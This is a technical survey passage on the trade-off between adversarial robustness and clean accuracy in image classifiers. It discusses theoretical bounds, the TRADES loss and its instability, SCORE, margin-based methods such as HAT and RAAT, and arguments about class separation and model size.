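Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, object that the artificial example allows the wrong kind of attack. They call a perturbation consistent if it leaves the label probabilities unchanged, so that P(y | x′) = P(y | x) for the altered input x′. The attack on the weak features is not consistent. A typical input of class +1 has x₁ = +1 and a weak-feature average of 0.03. After the attack the average is −0.03, and the odds are more than three million to one that an input with these features belongs to class −1. Anyone who knew the distribution would label the altered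 input −1, but the robust classifier has to label it +1.

The attack is also larger than it seems. Each weak feature moves by only 0.06, but 10,000 of them move together, so the total change has an ℓ2 length of 6. This equals the distance between the centres of the two classes, measured over the weak features, so the attacker moves an input all the way from one class to the other.

Researchers choose perturbation budgets for images to rule out such changes, at least for a human observer. Raghunathan and colleagues conclude that a classifier with high clean and robust accuracy must exist for images, because humans achieve both. They raise the same objection to an example in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the TRADES training method. They attribute the loss of clean accuracy to limited training data instead.

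Tsipras and colleagues had already considered the example of humans. They reply that people are less accurate than machine learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. If so, humans are robust but give up some accuracy, as the theorem would predict. But people can also make mistakes for other reasons, such as unfamiliar categories, so their lower accuracy is not much evidence for this explanation.

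Tsipras et al. also argue that even if a perfect classifier exists, current models may depend on non-robust features and would lose accuracy when adversarial training stops them from using those features. This is easier to believe, and the experiments with relabelled images support it. But it doesn't imply that the loss is unavoidable, because if a perfect classifier exists, a richer model, more data or better training might find it.

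Whether robustness costs accuracy depends largely on how the attacker's budget compares with the distance between classes. Chowdhury and Urner (2021) made this precise for two classes in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*. If at most 1% of inputs are close enough to the Bayes classifier's decision boundary for an attacker to move them across it, the classifier with the best robust accuracy has a clean accuracy at most one percentage point below the maximum. But if the budget is even slightly too large, the most accurate and the most robust classifiers can disagree on half of all inputs, even when the classes do not overlap. Whether the usual budgets are too large for image datasets depends on the measured distance between their classes.

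Chowdhury and Urner would therefore let the required robustness vary from input to input, requiring less where the classes are close together. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) develops a similar idea, defining the most robust classifier that is still as accurate as the Bayes classifier. Both approaches remove the conflict by changing the goal, so they do not help someone who needs robustness to perturbations up to a fixed size at every input.

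Even with a fixed attack budget, equally robust classifiers can differ in clean accuracy. Suppose half of all inputs are at 0 on a line, the other half are at 1 with a different label, and an attacker can move each input by up to 0.51. No classifier can protect both groups, so the best possible robust accuracy is 50%. A classifier that gives every input the same label reaches 50% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is also 50%. A classifier with its boundary at 0.4 has the same robust accuracy and 100% clean accuracy. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, suggests that choosing carefully among the most robust classifiers could reduce the trade-off. Such a choice doesn't help in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, because their bound applies to every classifier.

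Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, give a more general bound on the tradeoff for two classes. If any classifier is allowed, the most robust classifier's boundary lies within a distance of order ε of the Bayes classifier's boundary, or of order √ε for less regular data. So for a given distribution of this kind, the two boundaries converge as ε shrinks. This does not contradict the artificial example, because the total perturbation there is as long as the distance between the class centres.

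### A loss that persists with unlimited data

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved that a conflict also arises in a broader family of distributions. The models are transformers that learn in context, meaning they adapt to a new task using labelled examples supplied with the input to classify, without changing their weights. They use linear attention, which simplifies the usual mechanism and makes proofs easier.

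In each task, the two classes are normally distributed with centres μ and −μ and the same covariance, which describes how far they spread in each direction. Tasks differ by a random rotation of the axes. The attacker can move each input by a limited ℓ2 distance.

Along directions where the features vary independently, the most accurate classifier gives direction i a weight of μᵢ/λᵢ, where λᵢ is the variance, so directions with less noise count for more. The most robust classifier uses μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ) instead, where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the attacker's budget. Adding τ has the most effect where the variance is small, so it reduces the weights that an attacker could exploit most easily.

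For example, suppose one feature has class means of ±1 and a variance of 1, and another has class means of ±0.2 and a variance of 0.01. The most accurate classifier gives them weights of 1 and 20. Its clean accuracy is 98.7%, but an ℓ2 attack of size about 0.54 reduces its accuracy to 0.5%. At that attack size, τ is 1, so the most robust classifier has weights of 0.5 and about 0.2. Its accuracy is 86% on clean data and 69% under the same attack.

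If the two variances were equal, adding τ would shrink both weights by the same factor and no prediction would change. The theorem's result therefore depends on r, the number of different variances among the directions in which the class centres differ. When r is 1, adversarial training does not reduce clean accuracy. When r is 2 or more and the budget is above zero, it reduces clean accuracy by a fixed positive amount, even with unlimited training tasks and unlimited examples of each. The theorem also requires at least r layers, a budget smaller than the length of μ, and a smooth loss function such as the logistic loss.

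Real data would rarely have exactly equal variances, so the condition on r is easy to meet. But the theorem does not guarantee a large loss. The objection of Raghunathan and colleagues also still applies, because the two clouds overlap and moving an input towards the other class changes the probabilities of its labels. The loss is not caused by too simple a model, since Kumano proves that the adversarially trained transformer approaches the lowest robust error any classifier can have.

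Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on two-class tasks from real images and tested them on classes they had not seen. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, a set of object images, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6% and robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. Clean accuracy varied by about 3 to 6 points between runs, so the small drop on Caltech-256 could be chance. The models also had limited training data, so the drops in clean accuracy could just as easily have come from too few examples as from a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the images.

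## TRADES: splitting robust error and weighting its two parts

Ordinary adversarial training computes its loss only on attacked inputs, so it has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. Zhang and colleagues added one in TRADES, a training method whose loss has a term for clean accuracy, a term for robustness, and a weight that balances them. They derived this loss by splitting robust error into two parts.

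### Clean error plus boundary error

Clean error, which Zhang and colleagues call natural error, is one minus clean accuracy, and robust error is one minus robust accuracy. Every clean error is also a robust error. The remaining robust errors are inputs that the classifier gets right until the attacker changes them. These inputs lie within the budget of the decision boundary, and their share is the boundary error. For every classifier, therefore:

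robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy, so its clean error is 12.86% and its boundary error is 43.10%, which add up to a robust error of 55.96%.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The label alternates between −1 and +1 in stretches of length ε, which is also the farthest the attacker can move an input. With ε = 0.1, there are ten stretches. They compare the Bayes classifier, which labels every stretch correctly, with a classifier that always outputs +1.

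| Classifier | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always +1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Every input is within 0.1 of a stretch with the other label, so the attacker can always change the Bayes classifier's answer. The constant classifier never changes its answer, but it is wrong on half the inputs.

The attack in this example moves inputs to places where the true label is different. An input at 0.05 has the label −1, but the attacker can move it to 0.12, where the label is +1. The Bayes classifier predicts +1 there, which is correct for the new position but counts as an error. This is why Raghunathan and colleagues object to the example. If the budget shrank to 0.01 and the stretches stayed the same, the attacker could flip only the 18% of inputs that lie within 0.01 of one of the nine borders. The Bayes classifier would then have lower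 clean error and lower robust error than the constant classifier.

### An upper bound that gradient descent can lower

Gradient descent cannot minimise these error rates directly, because a small change to the weights usually leaves the number of errors unchanged. Training usually minimises a surrogate loss instead, a function that stands in for the error count and has useful gradients.

Suppose a two-class classifier gives each input a score f(x) and predicts +1 when the score is positive. It is right when y·f(x) is positive, where y is the true label, +1 or −1. One surrogate for the error rate is the average logistic loss, φ(a) = log₂(1 + e^(−a)), with a = y·f(x). The loss equals 1 at a = 0 and is larger for negative values, so its average is never below the error rate. Zhang and colleagues also require the loss to be classification-calibrated, which means that wherever one label is more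 probable than the other, a score with the wrong sign has a higher expected loss than the best possible score. The logistic, hinge, sigmoid and exponential losses all qualify.

Their Theorem 3.1 bounds how far a classifier's robust error lies above the clean error of the Bayes classifier:

R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ) + E[ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ]

Here R_rob(f) is the robust error, R*_nat is the lowest possible clean error, R_φ(f) is the average surrogate loss on clean inputs, and R*_φ is the lowest possible value of that loss. The function ψ depends on the chosen loss and converts excess error into excess loss, and its inverse converts excess loss back into excess error. For the hinge loss, ψ leaves its input unchanged. λ can be any positive number.

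The proof bounds each part of the robust error separately. An existing result about calibrated losses shows that the excess clean error is at most ψ⁻¹ of the excess loss. For the boundary error, an attack changes the answer only if f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs, which makes their product negative and φ at least 1. For example, if f(x) is 2 and the worst attack lowers the score to −0.5, the product is −1, and the logistic loss φ with λ = 1 is 1.89. If the attack lowers the score only to 0.5, the answer doesn't change, but the loss is still 0.45. The average of φ over the data is therefore at least as large as the boundary error, and often larger.

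Zhang and colleagues also prove, in Theorem 3.2, that the bound is tight. For any value from 0 to 1 of the gap on the left side, there is a distribution, a classifier and a λ for which the two sides are almost equal, so no bound built from the same quantities can be lower in every case.

This result does not establish a trade-off. The proof uses a distribution with only two possible inputs, and the label +1 is at least as likely as −1 for both. Its classifier always predicts −1, so it has no boundary error and all its excess error is clean error. On this distribution, a classifier that always predicted +1 would have both the lowest possible clean error and the lowest possible robust error.

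A bound that is tight in a constructed case also may not be close for a trained network. To check this, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten 1s from 3s with ε = 0.1. The left side of the bound was about 0.006 and the right side about 0.012. The difference is tiny, but the bound is twice the true value, on a task where robust accuracy exceeds 99%.

### The TRADES loss and one step of training

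For two classes, TRADES minimises this loss:

E[ φ(y·f(x)) + max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ]

It resembles the bound but leaves out ψ⁻¹, and Zhang and colleagues rely on the choice of λ to make up for the omission. With more than two classes, the network outputs a probability for each class, and λ moves outside the loss. The common version, as Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, write it, is:

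E[ CE(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)) ], with β = 1/λ

CE is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they become more different. Ordinary adversarial training compares the prediction on the attacked image with the label, while the KL term in TRADES compares it with the prediction on the clean image and so can also use unlabelled images.

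Raising β makes TRADES favour networks whose predictions change less under attack. Suppose one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on a clean image and 0.6 under attack, and the rest goes to a single other class. Its cross-entropy is 0.223 and its KL term is 0.092. A second network gives 0.7 and 0.65, with a cross-entropy of 0.357 and a KL term of 0.006. At β = 1 the total losses are 0.315 and 0.362, so training favours the first network. At β = 6 they are 0.772 and 0.390, so it favours the second. With β = 0, TRADES is standard training. With a very large β, the loss is lowest for a network that gives every input the same answer.

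In each training step on CIFAR-10, TRADES takes a batch of 128 images and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each. Without the noise the attack could not start, because the KL divergence between the clean and attacked predictions is lowest at the clean image, where its gradient is zero. Ten PGD steps of size 0.007, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), then increase this divergence. Finally, the algorithm computes both terms of the loss and updates the weights once. Training can start from random or pretrained weights, so TRADES also fits into a two-phase schedule.

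### Results across the weights

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten different weights on the boundary term and attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031. Each boundary error below is the network's clean accuracy minus its accuracy under attack.

| β = 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
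| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

As the weight β grows, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by just 0.25 points and raises robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65%.

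The main comparison used a larger network, WideResNet-34-10. It had 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy at β = 1, and 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy at β = 6. Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy at β = 6 only to 56.43%. Standard training of the same architecture gave 95.29% clean accuracy.

Under the 20-step attack, Mądry and colleagues' network had 87.30% clean and 47.04% robust accuracy, so TRADES with β = 1 was better on both. But some of that lead may be due to robust overfitting in the older network. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, later trained a ResNet-18 with each method and kept the most robust checkpoint from each run. PGD training gave 82.46% clean accuracy and 48.39% under AutoAttack, and TRADES with β = 6 gave 81.47% and 49.14%. TRADES therefore gained 0.75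 points of robust accuracy and lost 0.99 points of clean accuracy, so the two methods seem to be at different points on much the same trade-off curve.

TRADES first became known through the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. Entrants defended classifiers for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, against the five best attacks from a parallel contest. The attackers could see only the predicted labels. The score was the average ℓ2 size of the smallest change that made a classifier fail. An entry based on TRADES won out of about 2,000 submissions, scoring 11.41% higher than the runner-up. This score is not comparable with robust accuracy at a fixed budget.

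### Why the identity does not imply a trade-off

The identity holds for every classifier, including a perfect one with no error of either kind. It is a way of counting errors and does not imply that reducing one kind increases the other. Of the ImageNet models that Reznik and colleagues tested, Swin-L has both a lower clean error than ResNet-101 (20.3% versus 29.0%) and a lower boundary error (17.4% versus 28.8%).

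The claim that one error must rise as the other falls needs a separate argument, such as the theorem that Tsipras and colleagues proved for their artificial distribution. Hongyang Zhang, the first author of the TRADES paper, later co-wrote *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), which argues against an inherent trade-off on standard image datasets.

The results across the weights show a trade-off, but only for one architecture, training set and training procedure. Changing β moves the model along the trade-off curve for that setup. A different network or more data could raise the curve or change its slope. Pang and colleagues found a much flatter curve when they trained a WideResNet-28-10 with a modified TRADES loss and a million synthetic images. Lowering β from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 88.60%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack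 stayed level, at 60.78% and 60.89%. Robust accuracy began to fall at β = 2, where it was 60.13% and clean accuracy was 89.28%.

### Runs that only look robust

Li and colleagues found that TRADES sometimes produces networks whose robustness is partly an illusion. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 several times with identical settings (β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a constant learning rate of 0.1), changing only the random seed. Two of the runs illustrate the problem:

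| Run | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Under AutoAttack, the unstable network is only about half as robust as the regular one, although it looks better in every way under PGD. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, succeeds against the unstable network far more often than PGD does, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

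The likely cause is that training can shrink the KL term in two ways. It can move the decision boundary away from the images, or it can make the loss so uneven around them that the gradients no longer help the attack find adversarial examples. In some epochs of an unstable run, the network classified the attacked training images more accurately than the clean ones, which should not happen if the attack is working.

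Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if accuracy under PGD exceeded accuracy under Square Attack by at least 8 points. On CIFAR-100, all ten runs were unstable at β = 1, seven of ten at β = 3 and none at β = 6. On CIFAR-10, one of six runs was unstable at β = 1 and none were at the higher values of β. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common.

TRADES also has its highest clean accuracy at low weights, so the problem can make the trade-off seem to disappear. In CIFAR-100 runs with a falling learning rate, reducing β from 6 to 1 raised average clean accuracy from 55.72% to 62.73%. Robust accuracy fell only from 29.40% to 28.80% under PGD, but from 24.40% to 4.82% under AutoAttack. The original CIFAR-10 experiments used only PGD and went down to β = 0.1, so their robust accuracies at the lowest weights may be too high.

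To repair unstable runs, Li and colleagues measured after each epoch how close the attack had come to a peak of the loss. If it had stopped too far away, they added random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. This made the results trustworthy and, with the same seeds that had produced unstable runs, raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as in regular runs.

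### Changing what the robust loss rewards

Pang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the usual definition of robust loss, which compares the model's prediction at the altered input x′ with the true label probabilities at the original input x. If the true probabilities at x and x′ differ, even a model that predicts them exactly at every input has a positive loss.

Suppose an image has a 90% probability of showing a cat, and an altered, less distinct version has a 60% probability. A model that predicts these probabilities exactly still has a divergence of 0.23 between the target (0.9) and its prediction on the altered image (0.6), even though "cat" is the best answer for both. Training can lower the loss by making the predictions more alike than the true probabilities are, which Pang and colleagues call an overcorrection towards smoothness.

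Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the prediction at x′ with the true probabilities at x′:

| Usual robust loss | SCORE |
|---|---|
| E[ max over x′ of KL(p(y given x) ‖ p_θ(y given x′)) ] | E[ max over x′ of KL(p(y given x′) ‖ p_θ(y given x′)) ] |

Here p is the true distribution and p_θ is the model's. A model that matches the true probabilities everywhere has a SCORE of zero, so by this definition the most accurate model is also the most robust. If every allowed perturbation is consistent, meaning it leaves the label probabilities unchanged, the two losses are identical.

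The new definition removes the conflict from the loss, but clean and robust accuracy may still conflict, depending on the data. Pang and colleagues test robust accuracy in the usual way and assume that no allowed perturbation changes the most probable label. Under that assumption, the Bayes classifier already has the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy. The interval example and the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues both violate the assumption. SCORE therefore identifies a flaw in the training objective for data without an inherent conflict, but it cannot show whether real images are such data.

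Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so training cannot minimise SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues show that if a proper distance replaces the KL divergence, SCORE differs from the usual robust loss by at most a constant C. C is the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget, averaged over inputs. Minimising the usual loss therefore lowers SCORE at first, but pushing the loss below C makes SCORE rise again. They suggest this as a possible explanation of robust overfitting.

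Plain distances trained poorly, so Pang and colleagues used the squared difference between the probabilities. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and β = 6, replacing KL in TRADES with squared error and capping the loss raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.75% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.14% to 49.57%. The gain in clean accuracy is far larger than the variation between their five runs, while the gain in robust accuracy is close to that variation. The result is an improvement on the original TRADES loss at that weight, with the same network and data. It is weaker evidence for their diagnosis, because squared error also changes the gradients, so images the network gets badly wrong have less influence. Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off remains when training data are limited.

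### Margins wider than robustness requires

Robustness at budget ε requires the classifier's boundary to be at least ε away from each image, and any greater distance adds nothing. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training pushes the boundary further than necessary along some of the directions an attacker would use. They argue that this lowers clean accuracy, because moving the boundary away from one class moves it towards another. According to *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022), the excess distance affects more images as the budget grows, especially those already near the boundary.

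To limit the excess, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli add deliberately mislabelled examples to the training data. Their method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds a term for these examples to the TRADES loss (*Improving Adversarial Robustness*). They report notably better clean accuracy without a loss of robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) collect slightly less favourable results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. HAT has 59.19% clean and 23.75% robust accuracy, compared with 55.39% and 24.51% for TRADES in their own runs. HAT's clean accuracy is therefore 3.8 points higher and its robust accuracy 0.8 points lower, though the two results come from different training set-ups.

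Wang and colleagues tested whether images near the boundary need strong perturbations during training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 and picked out the correctly classified training images that an attack of 0.8/255 could make the model misclassify. Reducing the perturbations on these images to 0.8/255, or to zero, had almost no effect on robust accuracy, and reducing them to 0.8/255 improved clean accuracy. When they weakened the perturbations on all the other images instead, robust accuracy fell sharply. This suggests that attacking the most vulnerable images at full strength lowers clean accuracy and adds almost no robustness.

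Their method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), uses smaller perturbations for these images and adds a term to the loss. To compute this term, RAAT makes two randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image, attacks both and blends the results. The term penalizes any difference between the network's prediction on the blend and its predictions on the two unattacked copies, blended in the same proportions. This is meant to let the network's internal features change gradually with the input, as long as the predicted label stays the same. Cons-AT, an earlier method, instead trains the network to make matching predictions on the two attacked copies.

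Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs:

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.92% / 46.74% | 87.49% / 50.96% | 56.56% / 25.02% |
| TRADES | 79.67% / 47.62% | 85.35% / 51.88% | 55.39% / 24.51% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% / 47.72% | 86.90% / 50.83% | 58.53% / 25.39% |
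| RAAT | 83.69% / 47.94% | 87.54% / 51.76% | 58.53% / 25.65% |

RAAT's clean accuracy is 2 to 4 points higher than that of TRADES at about the same robustness. Its lead over Cons-AT on the ResNet-18 is at most 0.3 points in either clean or robust accuracy, about as large as the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues also added their technique to ReBAT, a stronger recent method, using a PreActResNet-18. On CIFAR-10 this gave 82.76% clean and 51.65% robust accuracy, compared with 82.09% and 50.72% for ReBAT alone.

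Differences between baselines are as large as many of these gains. Pang and colleagues' unmodified TRADES network, also a ResNet-18 tested with AutoAttack, is 1.8 points more accurate on clean images and 1.5 points more robust than the one Wang and colleagues trained. The squared-error version from 2022 has a clean accuracy of 83.75%, slightly above RAAT's, and a robust accuracy of 49.57%, which is 1.6 points above RAAT's. On the WideResNet-28-10, RAAT's clean accuracy is still about 7 points below the 94.78% of RobustBench's standard model with the same architecture.

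## Whether a flexible enough classifier can be both accurate and robust

No training method can recover the lost clean accuracy unless some classifier is both accurate and robust. Such a classifier could exist without training being able to find it. Yang and colleagues argue that one exists for standard image datasets, because images of different classes are far enough apart.

### A classifier built from distances

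A classifier can have 100% clean and robust accuracy if any two inputs with different labels are more than 2ε apart. One such classifier assigns each input to the class whose nearest possible member is closest. An unmodified cat picture is at distance 0 from the cats and more than 2ε from the dogs. If an attacker moves it by up to ε, it is at most ε from the cats and still more than ε from the dogs, so the classifier still labels it a cat.

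The classifier here needs every image that could belong to each class, whereas ordinary nearest-neighbour classification compares an input only with the training examples. The construction proves that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but it isn't a usable method because nobody has all those images.

Yang and colleagues then measured ℓ∞ distances in four datasets, including SVHN (photographed house numbers) and a nine-class version of ImageNet. They left out a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. As a check, they repeated the measurement after assigning labels at random.

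| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Closest differently labelled training images | The same, with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

With the real labels, every distance between differently labelled images exceeds 2ε, including distances from test images to training images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, random labels also satisfy this condition, which weakens the argument. A classifier that robustly fits 50,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images must also exist, yet it would do no better than guessing on new images. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label is 0.479 with real labels and 0.476 with random ones. Two different photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least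 one colour value, which is enough to make their ℓ∞ distance large. Much of the measured separation therefore probably reflects how sparse 50,000 images are in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not whole distributions, but argue that close pairs must be rare because none turned up in the test sets. That is reassuring about those test sets, but samples of this size could still miss a dog picture within 2ε of a given cat picture.

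Evidence about the distributions themselves is indirect. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) scaled the same images to a range of resolutions. They found that the share of the input space that each class occupies shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. Several proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable assume that classes spread smoothly over the space, so they do not apply to photographs. But two compact classes can still touch, and in the same experiments adversarial examples became easier to construct at higher resolutions.

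### What training finds instead

Yang and colleagues also checked that ordinary networks can represent such a classifier, at least on a finite set of images. They trained a WideResNet-40-10 on the CIFAR-10 test images, and it classified 100% of them correctly when clean and 99.99% under attack.

Without that unfair advantage, PGD training of the same architecture gave these results at ε = 0.031:

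| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.84% | 83.51% |
| Robust accuracy | 93.45% | 43.51% |

Standard training gave 93.81% clean accuracy on the test images. The adversarially trained network was both accurate and robust on its training images, but less so on new ones. Robust overfitting probably explains some of the 50-point drop in robust accuracy.

To narrow the drop, Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With TRADES at β = 6 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 48.58% to 52.32%, while clean accuracy barely changed, from 84.46% to 84.69%. On SVHN with β = 3, clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods. The SVHN result supports this conclusion, since dropout is a standard tool and it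 improved both accuracies. However, a nine-point gap in clean accuracy remained on CIFAR-10, and each figure comes from a single run.

### A task on which simple classifiers must choose

A robust classifier may exist but be too complicated for the models in use. Nakkiran (2019) constructed an example of such a task in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*. The label y is +1 or −1, and each feature independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The attacker can change every feature by up to 0.5.

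Suppose an example of class +1 has five features, (1, 1, 1, −1, −1). A linear classifier that adds them up gets 1 and correctly predicts +1. The attacker subtracts 0.5 from each feature, giving (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −1.5, −1.5). The sum is now −1.5, so the classifier wrongly predicts −1. A classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 recovers the original values and correctly predicts +1.

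As in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, an accurate classifier has to combine many weak features. The mean of y times a feature is 0.02 (Nakkiran's text has 0.01, a slip that does not affect the argument), while the attacker can shift each feature by 0.5. Adding more features therefore helps on clean inputs and hurts under attack:

| Features added up | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, plain sum | Robust accuracy, rounding first |
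|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 51.5% | 13.3% | 51.5% |
| 101 | 58.0% | about 0% | 58.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.7% | about 0% | 97.7% |

Nakkiran proves that for all linear classifiers with weights of 0 or 1, robust error approaches one as clean error approaches zero. Rounding the features avoids this trade-off, so it is not inherent in the data. Rounding works because an attacked feature has a value such as 0.5, which no clean feature has. It would not help with the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, where an attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution of the other class.

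MNIST resembles this task, since most of its pixels are close to black or white. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports that adding a layer that rounds the pixels was enough to nearly match the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1. Colour photographs use the whole range of values, so rounding them that coarsely would destroy information the classifier needs.

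Rounding is easy to compute, but Nakkiran's other construction has no easily computed robust solution. The input is a string of bits plus one tiny extra feature that reveals the label. A standard classifier uses the tiny feature and is always right. An attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to work out the label from the bits, and Nakkiran chooses a rule for which this takes exponential time. He accepts that such a rule is unlikely in nature, but accuracy and robustness would still conflict if the rule were only too hard for the networks in use.

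Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found a milder version of this pattern in CIFAR-10. They split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The components after the first 512 hold only about 2% of the variation, yet a standard network trained on those alone reached about 85% test accuracy. When they restored the 16 largest components and left out only the middle ones, a standard network reached 86% and a robust one 35%. The low-variation components were enough for the standard network, but even a small attack can overwrite them.

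### How large the network would have to be

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) replied directly to Yang and colleagues in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. They agree that separated classes guarantee that a robust classifier exists, and they prove that a network with roughly N × d weights can robustly fit N separated training examples in d dimensions. But for some separated classes, low robust error on new inputs requires a network whose size grows exponentially with d, even though a flat boundary divides the classes perfectly when the inputs are not attacked.

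The proof places one point at every position of a grid and shifts each slightly above or below a flat surface, according to its class. Points of different classes are well separated because they occupy different grid positions. A classifier can read the class from the height, but an attacker can erase that shift, so a robust classifier must store the class of every position. With ten positions along each of ten directions, it must store ten billion labels, which can form any pattern. This is a worst case, and photographs surely have more structure than an arbitrary pattern. If the data lie on a surface with k dimensions, fewer than the input's d, the required classifier size can still be exponential, but in k instead of d.

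*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) reached a milder requirement by asking only for a smooth fit to the training data. It measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If the labels are partly random, and a model with p parameters fits n examples with d input dimensions so closely that it must have memorised some of the randomness, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(nd/p), ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for how much noise it memorised. A smooth fit therefore needs about nd parameters, although about n are enough to fit the data.

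The reason is that in many dimensions a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere. Bubeck and Sellke assume this property of the data distribution, and it holds for a broad family of distributions. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L therefore has only about an e^(−nd/L²) chance of matching n random labels. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

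For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke guess an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which implies that a robust network needs one to ten million parameters. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained became robust with between 200,000 and three million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust networks at the time had 100 million to one billion, and they suggest that good robust ImageNet models may not exist yet because the networks are too small. They call these estimates highly speculative, and the ImageNet estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension. They used about 2,000 but also cite a measurement of about 40, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million parameters.

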